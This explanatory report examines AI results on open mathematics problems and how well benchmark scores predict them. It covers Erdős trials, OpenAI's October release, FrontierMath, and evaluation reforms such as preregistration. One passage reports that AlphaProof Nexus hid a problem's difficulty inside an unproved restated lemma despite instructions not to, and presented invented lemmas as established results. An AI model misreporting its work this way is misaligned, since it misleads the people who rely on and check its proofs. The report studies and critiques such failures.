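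In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its Aletheia system on all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports both the failures and the successes, with those figures placed prominently on Tao's advice.

Aletheia's checker, which reads its arguments in ordinary prose, passed 212 of the 700 responses as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded 200 of these and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade.

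| Grade | Responses | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically right, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Right, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Right and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Aletheia's precision was therefore 31.5% if any valid argument counts, or 6.5% if the argument has to answer the question Erdős meant. The gap comes from the 50 responses in the second row. Some problems had mistakes in their wording, on the website or in Erdős's papers, that made them too easy. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia used an unintended one, because nobody had given it the website's definitions. Checking the arguments in Lean wouldn't have caught either kind of error, since the arguments were valid.

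For five of the nine published results, Aletheia pointed to an existing solution. For the other four, it produced its own argument, and people later found a solution in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of those four problems, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs and concluded that it hadn't taken its four arguments directly from the published solutions, though it could have learned them in training.

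The four new results were modest. Two answered only one part of a problem with several parts, and another followed immediately from published theorems. The team thought none of the four deserved a paper by itself. For the most interesting result, on problem 1051, four of five graders accepted the original argument, but the fifth thought it skipped too much because an important step was described only as "standard". The graders never agreed, so the team published the argument from a different run.

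Four new solutions out of 700 is a solve rate of 0.6%. This is a minimum, because no one graded the 488 responses that the checker rejected. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against using 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix new solutions with published ones and the 700 rely on the website's labels. It counts five of the 13 as new and eight as published, but one of the five later turned up in the literature. The team had earlier thought that nine of its solutions were new. Every reduction came from searching the literature rather than from finding a mathematical error.

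The grades also allow a rough estimate of how often Aletheia's checker passed wrong solutions. At least 63 of Aletheia's 700 responses were right, so at most 637 were wrong, and the checker passed at least 137 of those, or more than a fifth. In the earlier example, where 3% of solutions were right, a checker could pass only about 0.3% of the wrong ones for nine in ten of the solutions presented to be correct. Aletheia ran on a model from late 2025, and current checkers may be much better, but no company has published the same figures for a newer system on a set this large.

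### The run on 353 Lean statements

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave AlphaProof Nexus all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean library. In each attempt, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote partial proofs, read Lean's error messages and tried again. A cheaper model ranked the partial proofs so that the system could build on the most promising ones. Each attempt ended when the system found a proof or reached 3,000 rounds.

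The system proved nine statements, or 2.5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 4.8%. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the problems unambiguously solved, which would lower the rate to roughly 1%.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but about 38 attempts failed for every one that succeeded. The failed attempts ran to the limit, so each probably cost more than a successful one. At $300 an attempt, each proof would have cost nearly $12,000 including the failures, close to the $10,000 per solution in the later Erdős trial.

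The team also ran three simpler versions of the system on the nine statements it had solved. The simplest, in which the copies of Gemini worked independently, proved all nine but cost more on the hardest ones. This suggests that most of the ability came from the language model rather than the scaffold. The team didn't run the simpler versions on the other 344 statements, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have solved any that the full system missed.

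A random sample of the failures showed two patterns. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in slightly different words, even after the team told it not to. In several other cases, it presented an unproved lemma as an established result, but the result was invented. First Proof's referees found much the same problems in prose proofs. Lean rejects such arguments automatically, but a reader of a prose proof would have to notice the gap.

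### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given to an internal model. In September, OpenAI had described this model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

The release addressed Tao's complaints more fully than most announcements do. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing used, which was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. However, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

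The solve rate depends on what counts as solving a problem. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

- Counting every result, the rate is 372 / 4,000 = 9.3%.
- Counting only the full solutions, about 234 of them, it is 5.9%.

Both figures are approximate, partly because OpenAI gave only a round number for the attempts. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) also describes the 372 as families of problems. If OpenAI posed several problems from one family and the model solved them all, the rate per problem would be higher.

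The three-hour average covers only successful attempts. If failed attempts took as long, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking in total. The most celebrated result in the release, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure and presumably took much longer.

The 9% rate also applies only to the problems that OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45%, which suggests that the choice of problems or the budget can change the rate a lot. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI hadn't shared how it selected the problems or how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 gives an overall failure rate, but nobody can estimate the success rate on other problems without knowing how OpenAI selected these.

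### Why three withdrawals don't give the precision

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. It invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Within four days of the release, another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs.

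Three out of 722 is 0.4%, so it is tempting to conclude that the model is right more than 99% of the time when it presents a solution. But precision counts everything a model presents as correct, whereas readers saw only what OpenAI chose to release. Two hypothetical models could produce the same release with completely different precision:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions the model presents | 400 | 2,000 |
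| Correct solutions | 360 | 360 |
| Precision | 90% | 18% |
| Wrong solutions the company catches | 28 | 1,628 |
| Solutions released | 372 | 372 |
| Wrong solutions released | 12 | 12 |

To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how often the model admitted that it had no solution to the other 3,600 or so problems, and how often it presented a wrong one that OpenAI rejected. If Feng and colleagues had published only the 13 meaningful solutions from the DeepMind study, readers would have seen no errors from a system that was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

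The withdrawals don't give the error rate of the released manuscripts either, since people had read very little of the manuscripts by then. Wilton expected that checking the results in his own area would take months. Xie studied 38 of the 372 families, about a tenth, but was looking for reusable ideas and didn't certify the proofs.

The eleven OpenAI preprints in which OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes were also part of this release. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify was running on GPT-6 Astra, so a weaker model with a good scaffold caught mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had missed. Including the October corrections, 17 to 28 manuscripts, or 2% to 4% of the release, had known problems by late November. The range depends on how many of the eleven preprints OpenAI had already repaired.

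The true share with mistakes is probably much higher. If a quarter of the manuscripts had no such mistakes, the chance that eleven picked at random would all contain one is only about 4%. These eleven weren't picked at random, though. They concerned major problems and probably had longer proofs than most. Their main conclusions survived revision.

Published human work has small errors too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) checked the statements of 50 theorems from one of the field's most selective journals. Seven were false as printed because the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. By that standard, 14 repairs among 722 new manuscripts is not alarming.

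Errors in the release may also spread between manuscripts, as the sign error did. One manuscript presents a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a question open for decades. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. Counting such manuscripts as separate successes overstates the amount of independent evidence.

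Lean proofs remove most of these doubts for part of the release. After the withdrawals, 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or 42%, had a Lean proof of their main result, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The share of problems with a Lean proof may be quite different, because there are about two manuscripts for each problem.

For those 300, the remaining risk is that the Lean statement doesn't match the original problem. Such mismatches are common. The *Annals* project's mathematicians wrote their 50 statements by hand and reviewed them, yet AI audits found mistakes in 11. In October, the public library used for the Erdős trials had 3,604 statements and had needed 511 corrections for such mismatches. The risk is much smaller when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. For example, OpenAI's result on the Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines to state and uses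 the Lean library's existing definition of the zeta function.

### Which problems fall, and why

Feng and colleagues thought the problems that Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could have easily solved any of them, except possibly problem 1051. Tao took a similar view in the spring of 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he described AI models as good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", with scattered successes among "a big sea of unreported failures".

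Obscurity doesn't explain the October release nearly as well. According to Proofs and Prompts, the group theorist Xiaolei Wu found that OpenAI's list contained almost all the major open problems in his field, including one about Thompson's group F that he had tried many times to solve with ChatGPT. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Even if OpenAI gave the model all 500, it had some success on 18% of them, compared with at most 8% of the rest. The higher rate doesn't show that important problems are easier for AI, since OpenAI may have used more computing on them, but the model clearly wasn't limited to forgotten questions.

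Another explanation is that models know far more techniques than any one person and can apply them in unexpected places. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao offered a version of this at the July congress, saying that AI draws its success from "very mature theories and textbooks". The unit distance disproof fits this explanation well, as does OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros with real part above 7/8. The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, yet the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

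Mathematicians disagree about how much credit this kind of recombination deserves. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered about as far apart as possible. The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and noted that mathematicians also tend to reuse a few tricks throughout their careers. If recombination is the models' main strength, they should do worst on problems that need a theory no one has developed yet. The success on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle this, because it isn't yet clear how much of that proof is new theory.

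Of the 372 results in October, 78 (21%) were counterexamples, and most of the others proved or disproved a general statement. AI's successes that month were therefore not mainly on conjectures that one example can refute, even though a computer can search through many candidates for such an example.

Success in formal runs also depends on how well Lean's library covers the subject. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where the library is well developed and problems often split into manageable steps. Library coverage can't explain much of the October pattern, because OpenAI published many of the arguments in prose and planned to add Lean versions later.

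The record of successes also depends on which problems people have tried. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, found that the problems in these papers overlap substantially with existing collections such as Bloom's. It treats its catalogue as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of what AI has solved. A field with a convenient public list of problems will produce more announced solutions even if its problems are no easier for AI.

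Testing any of these explanations requires knowing which problems the model failed to solve as well as which it solved. Wu noticed that OpenAI's results didn't include the Whitehead conjecture, another famous problem close to his field. Its absence is evidence about which problems are hard for AI if the model tried it and failed, but not if OpenAI never posed it.

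## Comparing scores with later results

Trials on open problems and the companies' own announcements provide outcomes that don't come from any benchmark. These outcomes allow a direct test of predictive validity, by checking whether higher-scoring models solved more open problems and whether scores rose before the solutions arrived.

### Five models on two tests

All five models in the Erdős trial have scores on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI published four of these scores when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the fifth.

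| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Erdős conjectures settled, of 68 | Expected on a single scale of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0 | 0.2 |

Astra comes first on both FrontierMath and the conjectures, but the other four models all scored zero on the conjectures, so the comparison shows little else. Even if FrontierMath scores were unrelated to success on the conjectures, the top scorer would be the one successful model a fifth of the time.

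The last column uses the Rasch model from earlier, with the conjectures' difficulty set so that Astra is expected to settle exactly two. At that difficulty, the other four models are expected to settle about 1.1 conjectures in total, with about a one-in-three chance of settling none. The results are consistent with a single scale of ability. But the difficulty was set from Astra's result, so nobody could have calculated that column before the result was known.

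A score of zero is also weak evidence about what a model can contribute elsewhere. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Adamczewski and Bloom report that he said he discovered it using Claude Fable 5, which settled none of the 68 conjectures.

Easier open problems allow a slightly better comparison, because more than one model solves some of them. In Adamczewski's trial on integer-sequence conjectures, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%, while GPT-5.5 settled 26% with a quarter of their budget. Judging by how much larger budgets helped in that trial, GPT-5.5 might have reached about 32% with the same budget. The three models rank in the same order on FrontierMath, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The gap between Fable 5 and Sol is far too small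 to be good evidence of which is better.

*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) measures another outcome, whether a model can improve the best proved bounds on an unknown quantity. One of its ten problems concerns Golomb rulers, which have marks placed so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. The unknown quantity is the length of the shortest ruler with n marks. For 28 marks, the benchmark's current bounds are 536 and 585. A model has to submit a formula or program that gives a bound for every n, with a Lean proof that the bound is valid, never worse than the current record and better for at least one n.

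Agents running Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.2% on Tier 4, improved each of the 20 records within an hour, but none of their bounds beat those in the published literature. Newer agents, running Fable 5.1 on 19 records and Opus 5.5 on the other, then improved 19 of the 20 further. The number of records matching the leading term of the best published bound rose from four to ten.

That agrees with the ranking on FrontierMath, but Manrique and colleagues say it isn't a controlled comparison of models. The newer agents had up to about two hours per record, could consult a second language model, and started from the earlier agents' results. At the end, eight of the ten problems still had at least one record that was asymptotically behind the published bound, meaning it falls further behind as n grows. So a model that answers nearly nine in ten research-level questions can still fail to catch up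 with known results in about two hours.

### Whether rising scores gave warning

When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. The next table lists later scores alongside some of the main results on open problems.

| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | AI results on open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 29% | 13% | |
| December 2025 | 40% | | Four modest new results from 700 Erdős problems |
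| January 2026 | | 31% | |
| March 2026 | 50% | 38% | A hypergraph conjecture from 2019 |
| May 2026 | | | The unit distance conjecture |
| Mid-2026 (v2) | 87% | 88% | The three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture |
| August 2026 | | | OpenAI's ten results |
| September 2026 | 94% | 97.6% | Two of the 68 Erdős conjectures |
| October 2026 | | | Results on 372 problems |
| November 2026 | | | The Riemann hypothesis |

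Tier 4 scores rose from 13% to 38% in the five months to March, before the first historically significant proof came in May. That rise gave people reason to expect that models would soon do something new in mathematics.

Leaked answers don't clearly explain the rise to 38% either. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% and 42%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that mathematicians who read GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 solutions in January gave them mostly positive reviews, though some complained of imprecise explanations. The jump between March and mid-2026 is harder to interpret because the answer key changed in between.

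But the scores gave no date. The Rasch model suggests why, if we take the difficulty that fits Astra's two successes and apply it to earlier scores:

| Tier 4 score | Expected solutions among the 68 conjectures |
|---|---|
| 13% | 0.007 |
| 38% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.2 |
| 88% | 0.4 |
| 97.6% | 2.0 |

A benchmark score can rise from 13% to 88% while the expected number of solutions stays below one. The last ten points then raise that number fivefold. The first two scores come from the uncorrected version, so those models' real abilities were probably somewhat higher. For most of the period, FrontierMath scores rose rapidly with no visible progress on the hardest open problems, and no one could have told from the scores alone how much more improvement was needed.

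Todd describes a related mistake in his own forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Early gains on hard tests and open problems look negligible.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician expected it to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But when experts graded models' proofs for the spring 2025 USA olympiad, nearly every model they tested got less than 5% of the points. Olympiad problems require proofs rather than the short answers FrontierMath uses, so doing well on FrontierMath did not yet mean doing well on an olympiad. That summer, an AI system reached a certified gold-medal score at the 2025 international olympiad.

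Besides solutions to famous problems, we can track how often mathematicians use AI in their research. Epoch AI found that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 4% of preprints in April 2026 and in 25% by August. In 6%, they said that AI had contributed substantially to the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians disclosing AI use more often, but it still suggests that they found the models of mid-2026 much more useful than earlier ones, roughly as the scores implied.

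### Forecasters who discounted the scores

Doubting benchmarks can produce bad predictions too. In October 2026, Todd went back over 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. These are some of the misses:

| Forecast | What was expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
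| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| A major unsolved mathematics problem (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | Solved in 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

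The last row matters most because it concerns an unsolved problem. The forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and the question gave a Millennium Prize problem as an example. Todd thought AI had already reached this milestone in September with the Navier–Stokes result, but that is debatable because OpenAI's proof covers an easier version of the prize problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November clearly met it, about 28 years ahead of the median forecast. A mathematician worked with Claude on that proof, so it doesn't show that a model could have done it alone.

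Todd had put the chance of such a success by December 2027 at 7%. He says his estimate was low because he didn't expect FrontierMath to saturate so fast and thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". The second reason is the standard argument against inferring much from benchmark scores, and although it was reasonable, it led him to badly underestimate the chance of success.

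His scorecard has some weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to score, and several depend on the same underlying trend, so their failures aren't independent. The FrontierMath comparison is also slightly unfair to the forecasters. They were predicting scores on the original benchmark, where a score of 94% was probably unreachable because the answer key had so many errors. But the 40% score at the end of 2025 came before the corrections and already exceeded Todd's forecast for a year later.

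Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. People who read the scores cautiously were therefore right about how quickly AI would change the economy, but they underestimated what models would soon be able to do.

The Erdős trial showed that Astra's 97.6% score didn't mean, as of September, that it could solve most important open problems. But anyone who concluded then that solutions to such problems were years away would have been proved wrong within two months.

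### Results from models that outsiders can't test

Scores for public models also lag behind what the companies' unreleased models can do. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) explains that the company tries its models on open research problems during development, and that the unit distance disproof came out of an evaluation of an unreleased model. The Tier 4 scores published by then, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, came from models other than the one that produced the disproof, and from the uncorrected version of Tier 4.

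The same thing happened faster with the Erdős conjectures. By 29 October, 17 of them (25%) were on Adamczewski and Bloom's list of solved problems. Astra had settled only five of those 17 in Epoch AI's attempts. Many of the solutions came from the October release, which OpenAI attributes to an internal frontier model.

That 25% counts anyone's solutions, so it isn't the internal model's solve rate. OpenAI also didn't work under the trial's limits of $300 and one attempt. Its internal model didn't have to write its proofs in Lean for them to count, which may have helped a great deal. Still, a forecast based on Astra's 3% would have been far too low within about two months.

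FrontierMath could hardly have measured the improvement. Astra left only one private Tier 4 problem unsolved, so even a much stronger successor could solve at most one more. OpenAI says in its launch announcement that Astra has saturated the tier.

A reported score can also make a public model look better than it is. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% for the public version. OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer. A buyer who relied on OpenAI's figure would have expected about three times as many correct answers as the public version gave.

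### Software that passes tests and software people accept

Outside mathematics, the later result is often whether a person would use the work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this for code in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would accept each one. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

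Maintainers also reject some human-written changes, so METR mixed in 47 that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The study shows how much test scores overstate the amount of finished work, but it doesn't show the most that the agents could have achieved with feedback, because they had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would.

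Version 2.0 of FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, was released in October 2026 and grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. This is much lower than the roughly 80% that models reached on SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI abandoned it, but the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading.

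The choice of coding benchmark can even reverse the order of two models. Among the six models in OpenAI's launch table, Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on DeepSWE and last on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, while Claude Fable 5 came fifth on DeepSWE and first on FrontierCode. The top three on FrontierCode are only 0.2 points apart, so their order isn't meaningful, but Gemini's ten-point deficit is harder to dismiss. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode to write clean, mergeable code, and Astra still scored no higher than Fable 5.

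The comparison in cybersecurity is closer to the one in mathematics, because new software vulnerabilities keep appearing. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the older vulnerabilities, so it built a second set using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

| | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 vulnerabilities |
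|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Astra scored higher than Sol on both sets, but both models scored much lower on the new one. Astra led by about 22 points on the original set and scored seven times as high as Sol on the new set. These results again fit a single scale of ability, because if the new tasks were harder by the same amount for both models, Sol's two scores and Astra's 39% on the new set would imply about 98% for Astra on the original set. Leaked answers could have contributed to the high original scores. OpenAI also reports the new results as rates of arbitrary code execution, which may be a stricter standard than the original benchmark's.

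### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

Biology has the starkest contrast between answering questions and helping someone do the work. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked on biology tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all the core tasks.

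In the AI group, four people (5.2%) did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without AI. With so few completions, the trial had only a little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, so it doesn't rule out a useful effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

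The trial shows that a model can beat experts on a written test without turning novices into competent laboratory workers. Much of the difficulty of laboratory work lies in handling equipment, noticing that something has gone wrong and asking the right question about it, whereas a written test provides the question. The models are also more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of how much current ones could help the same novices.

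### Whether checkable and open-ended tasks are diverging

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that such gaps are getting worse. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, which a program can mark, and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a computer can mark each one, whereas expert judgement is slow and expensive. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, benchmark scores will become a worse guide to most real work as they rise, because nearly all benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks.

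A recent test of office work fits their view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's operations. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that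 are hard to score.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so the horizon describes capability much better than reliability. Extending the measure is also becoming difficult. A skilled person has to spend most of a working week on one 27-hour task to set its reference time, and models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so a human result is no longer the top of the scale.

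A model can improve on hard-to-score tasks while falling further behind its performance on checkable ones, because the two can rise at different speeds. Suppose its success rate goes from 50% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 35% on open-ended ones. The gap widens from 40 to 45 percentage points, but it narrows from 2.2 to 2.0 when measured in log-odds, the unit of ability in the Rasch model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could correctly describe these results as divergence, and METR could correctly describe them as catching up.

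A task can also change from one kind to the other. In early 2025 only an expert could mark a research-level proof, but by late 2026 models were writing many such proofs in Lean, where a computer can check them. Mathematics may be unusual, since nobody has an equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a report is persuasive or an experiment is worth running.

To settle the dispute, experts would have to grade the same kind of open-ended work repeatedly, by the same standards, as models improve. First Proof comes closest to this in mathematics, but its batches of ten problems are too small to measure a trend.

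## What evidence would justify calling a model a reliable reasoner

The inference from "this model scores 98% on research mathematics" to "this model reasons reliably" requires at least five premises, and most of them could be false without changing the score.

| Premise | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The questions were new to the model | It does as well on matched questions written after its training cutoff | Its score drops on them |
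| The marking was right | Experts who solve a random sample without seeing the answer key agree with it | They find enough wrong keys or lenient tests to change the result |
| The questions represent the target problems | Scores correctly forecast solve rates on a separately chosen set of target problems | Solve rates are far from the forecast, or models rank in a different order |
| Success repeats | Fresh attempts at problems the model has solved nearly always succeed | Many of them fail |
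| The model's claims can be trusted where no one can check them | Solutions it presents without any feedback turn out to be right when experts check them later | A substantial share turn out to be wrong |

If the questions were new to the model and the answers were marked correctly, the score is a fair measure of how well the model does on that benchmark. A broader claim, such as that the model is a reliable reasoner, requires evidence from outside the benchmark. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five hold.

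Whether a benchmark's questions are representative depends on which problems they are meant to represent. FrontierMath may represent problems that a specialist could solve in a week but still be a poor guide to performance on famous conjectures. Anyone who claims that a model is reliable therefore has to say which problems the claim covers.

Nobody can directly test whether a model's unchecked claims are right. The closest substitute is to record which solutions the model presents as correct, and only then check them. The result applies to unchecked claims only if those claims concern similar problems and the model works the same way when its answers won't be checked.

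### The 2025 review of construct validity

Most benchmark designers don't provide this kind of evidence. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

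| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | less than 10% |
| Choosing at least some questions at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Marking at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Reporting uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Giving evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

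The 17.1% matters because the usual standard error assumes that questions are drawn at random. Questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in subtle ways. For example, AIME problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so Bean and colleagues warn that AIME scores wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers.

"Measuring What Matters" makes eight recommendations for benchmark designers. They should define the ability being tested precisely, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions and explain the limits of any reused data. They should also prepare for contamination (for example, by keeping some questions private), report uncertainty, analyse the model's errors and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. Error analysis bears most directly on reasoning, because if a model fails mainly from lacking a fact or getting the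 answer format wrong, the score is partly measuring something other than reasoning.

Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K and judged the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions. They were less comfortable with treating the same scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

The percentages are rough. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything published since 2024. A designer could complete every item on the checklist without ever comparing scores with a later, separately measured outcome.

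### What mathematicians asked AI companies to publish

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. They take no payment for the work.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. For companies that do so anyway, it recommends publishing the following with each result that no person yet understands:

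- the model's name, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- a formal proof as far as possible, or a clear statement of how much has been formalised
- an account of how AI came to be used on that problem

A company that releases many results at once should also say how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. This would disclose the unreported failures, which are the largest of the information gaps Tao lists.

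OpenAI published its October release a week later and said it had drawn on these recommendations. It disclosed the number of problems attempted but not the model's name, and summarised the reasoning behind only ten results. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository, although AGMAI had asked for one that no AI company controls. AGMAI stressed that its advice did not endorse the results, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

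Even a company that complied fully would count its failures after it knew the results, and it would decide which problems were comparable. Outsiders could verify the count only if the company had fixed the list of problems beforehand.

### Registering the test in advance

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, compares AI evaluation to drug trials, where developers' incentives led them to bury evidence of side effects and of drugs that didn't work. Most jurisdictions now require developers to register a trial's methods and analysis plan before it starts. The paper proposes a similar protocol for AI, in which evaluators deposit their planned methods and analysis in a time-stamped repository and later report any departures from the plan.

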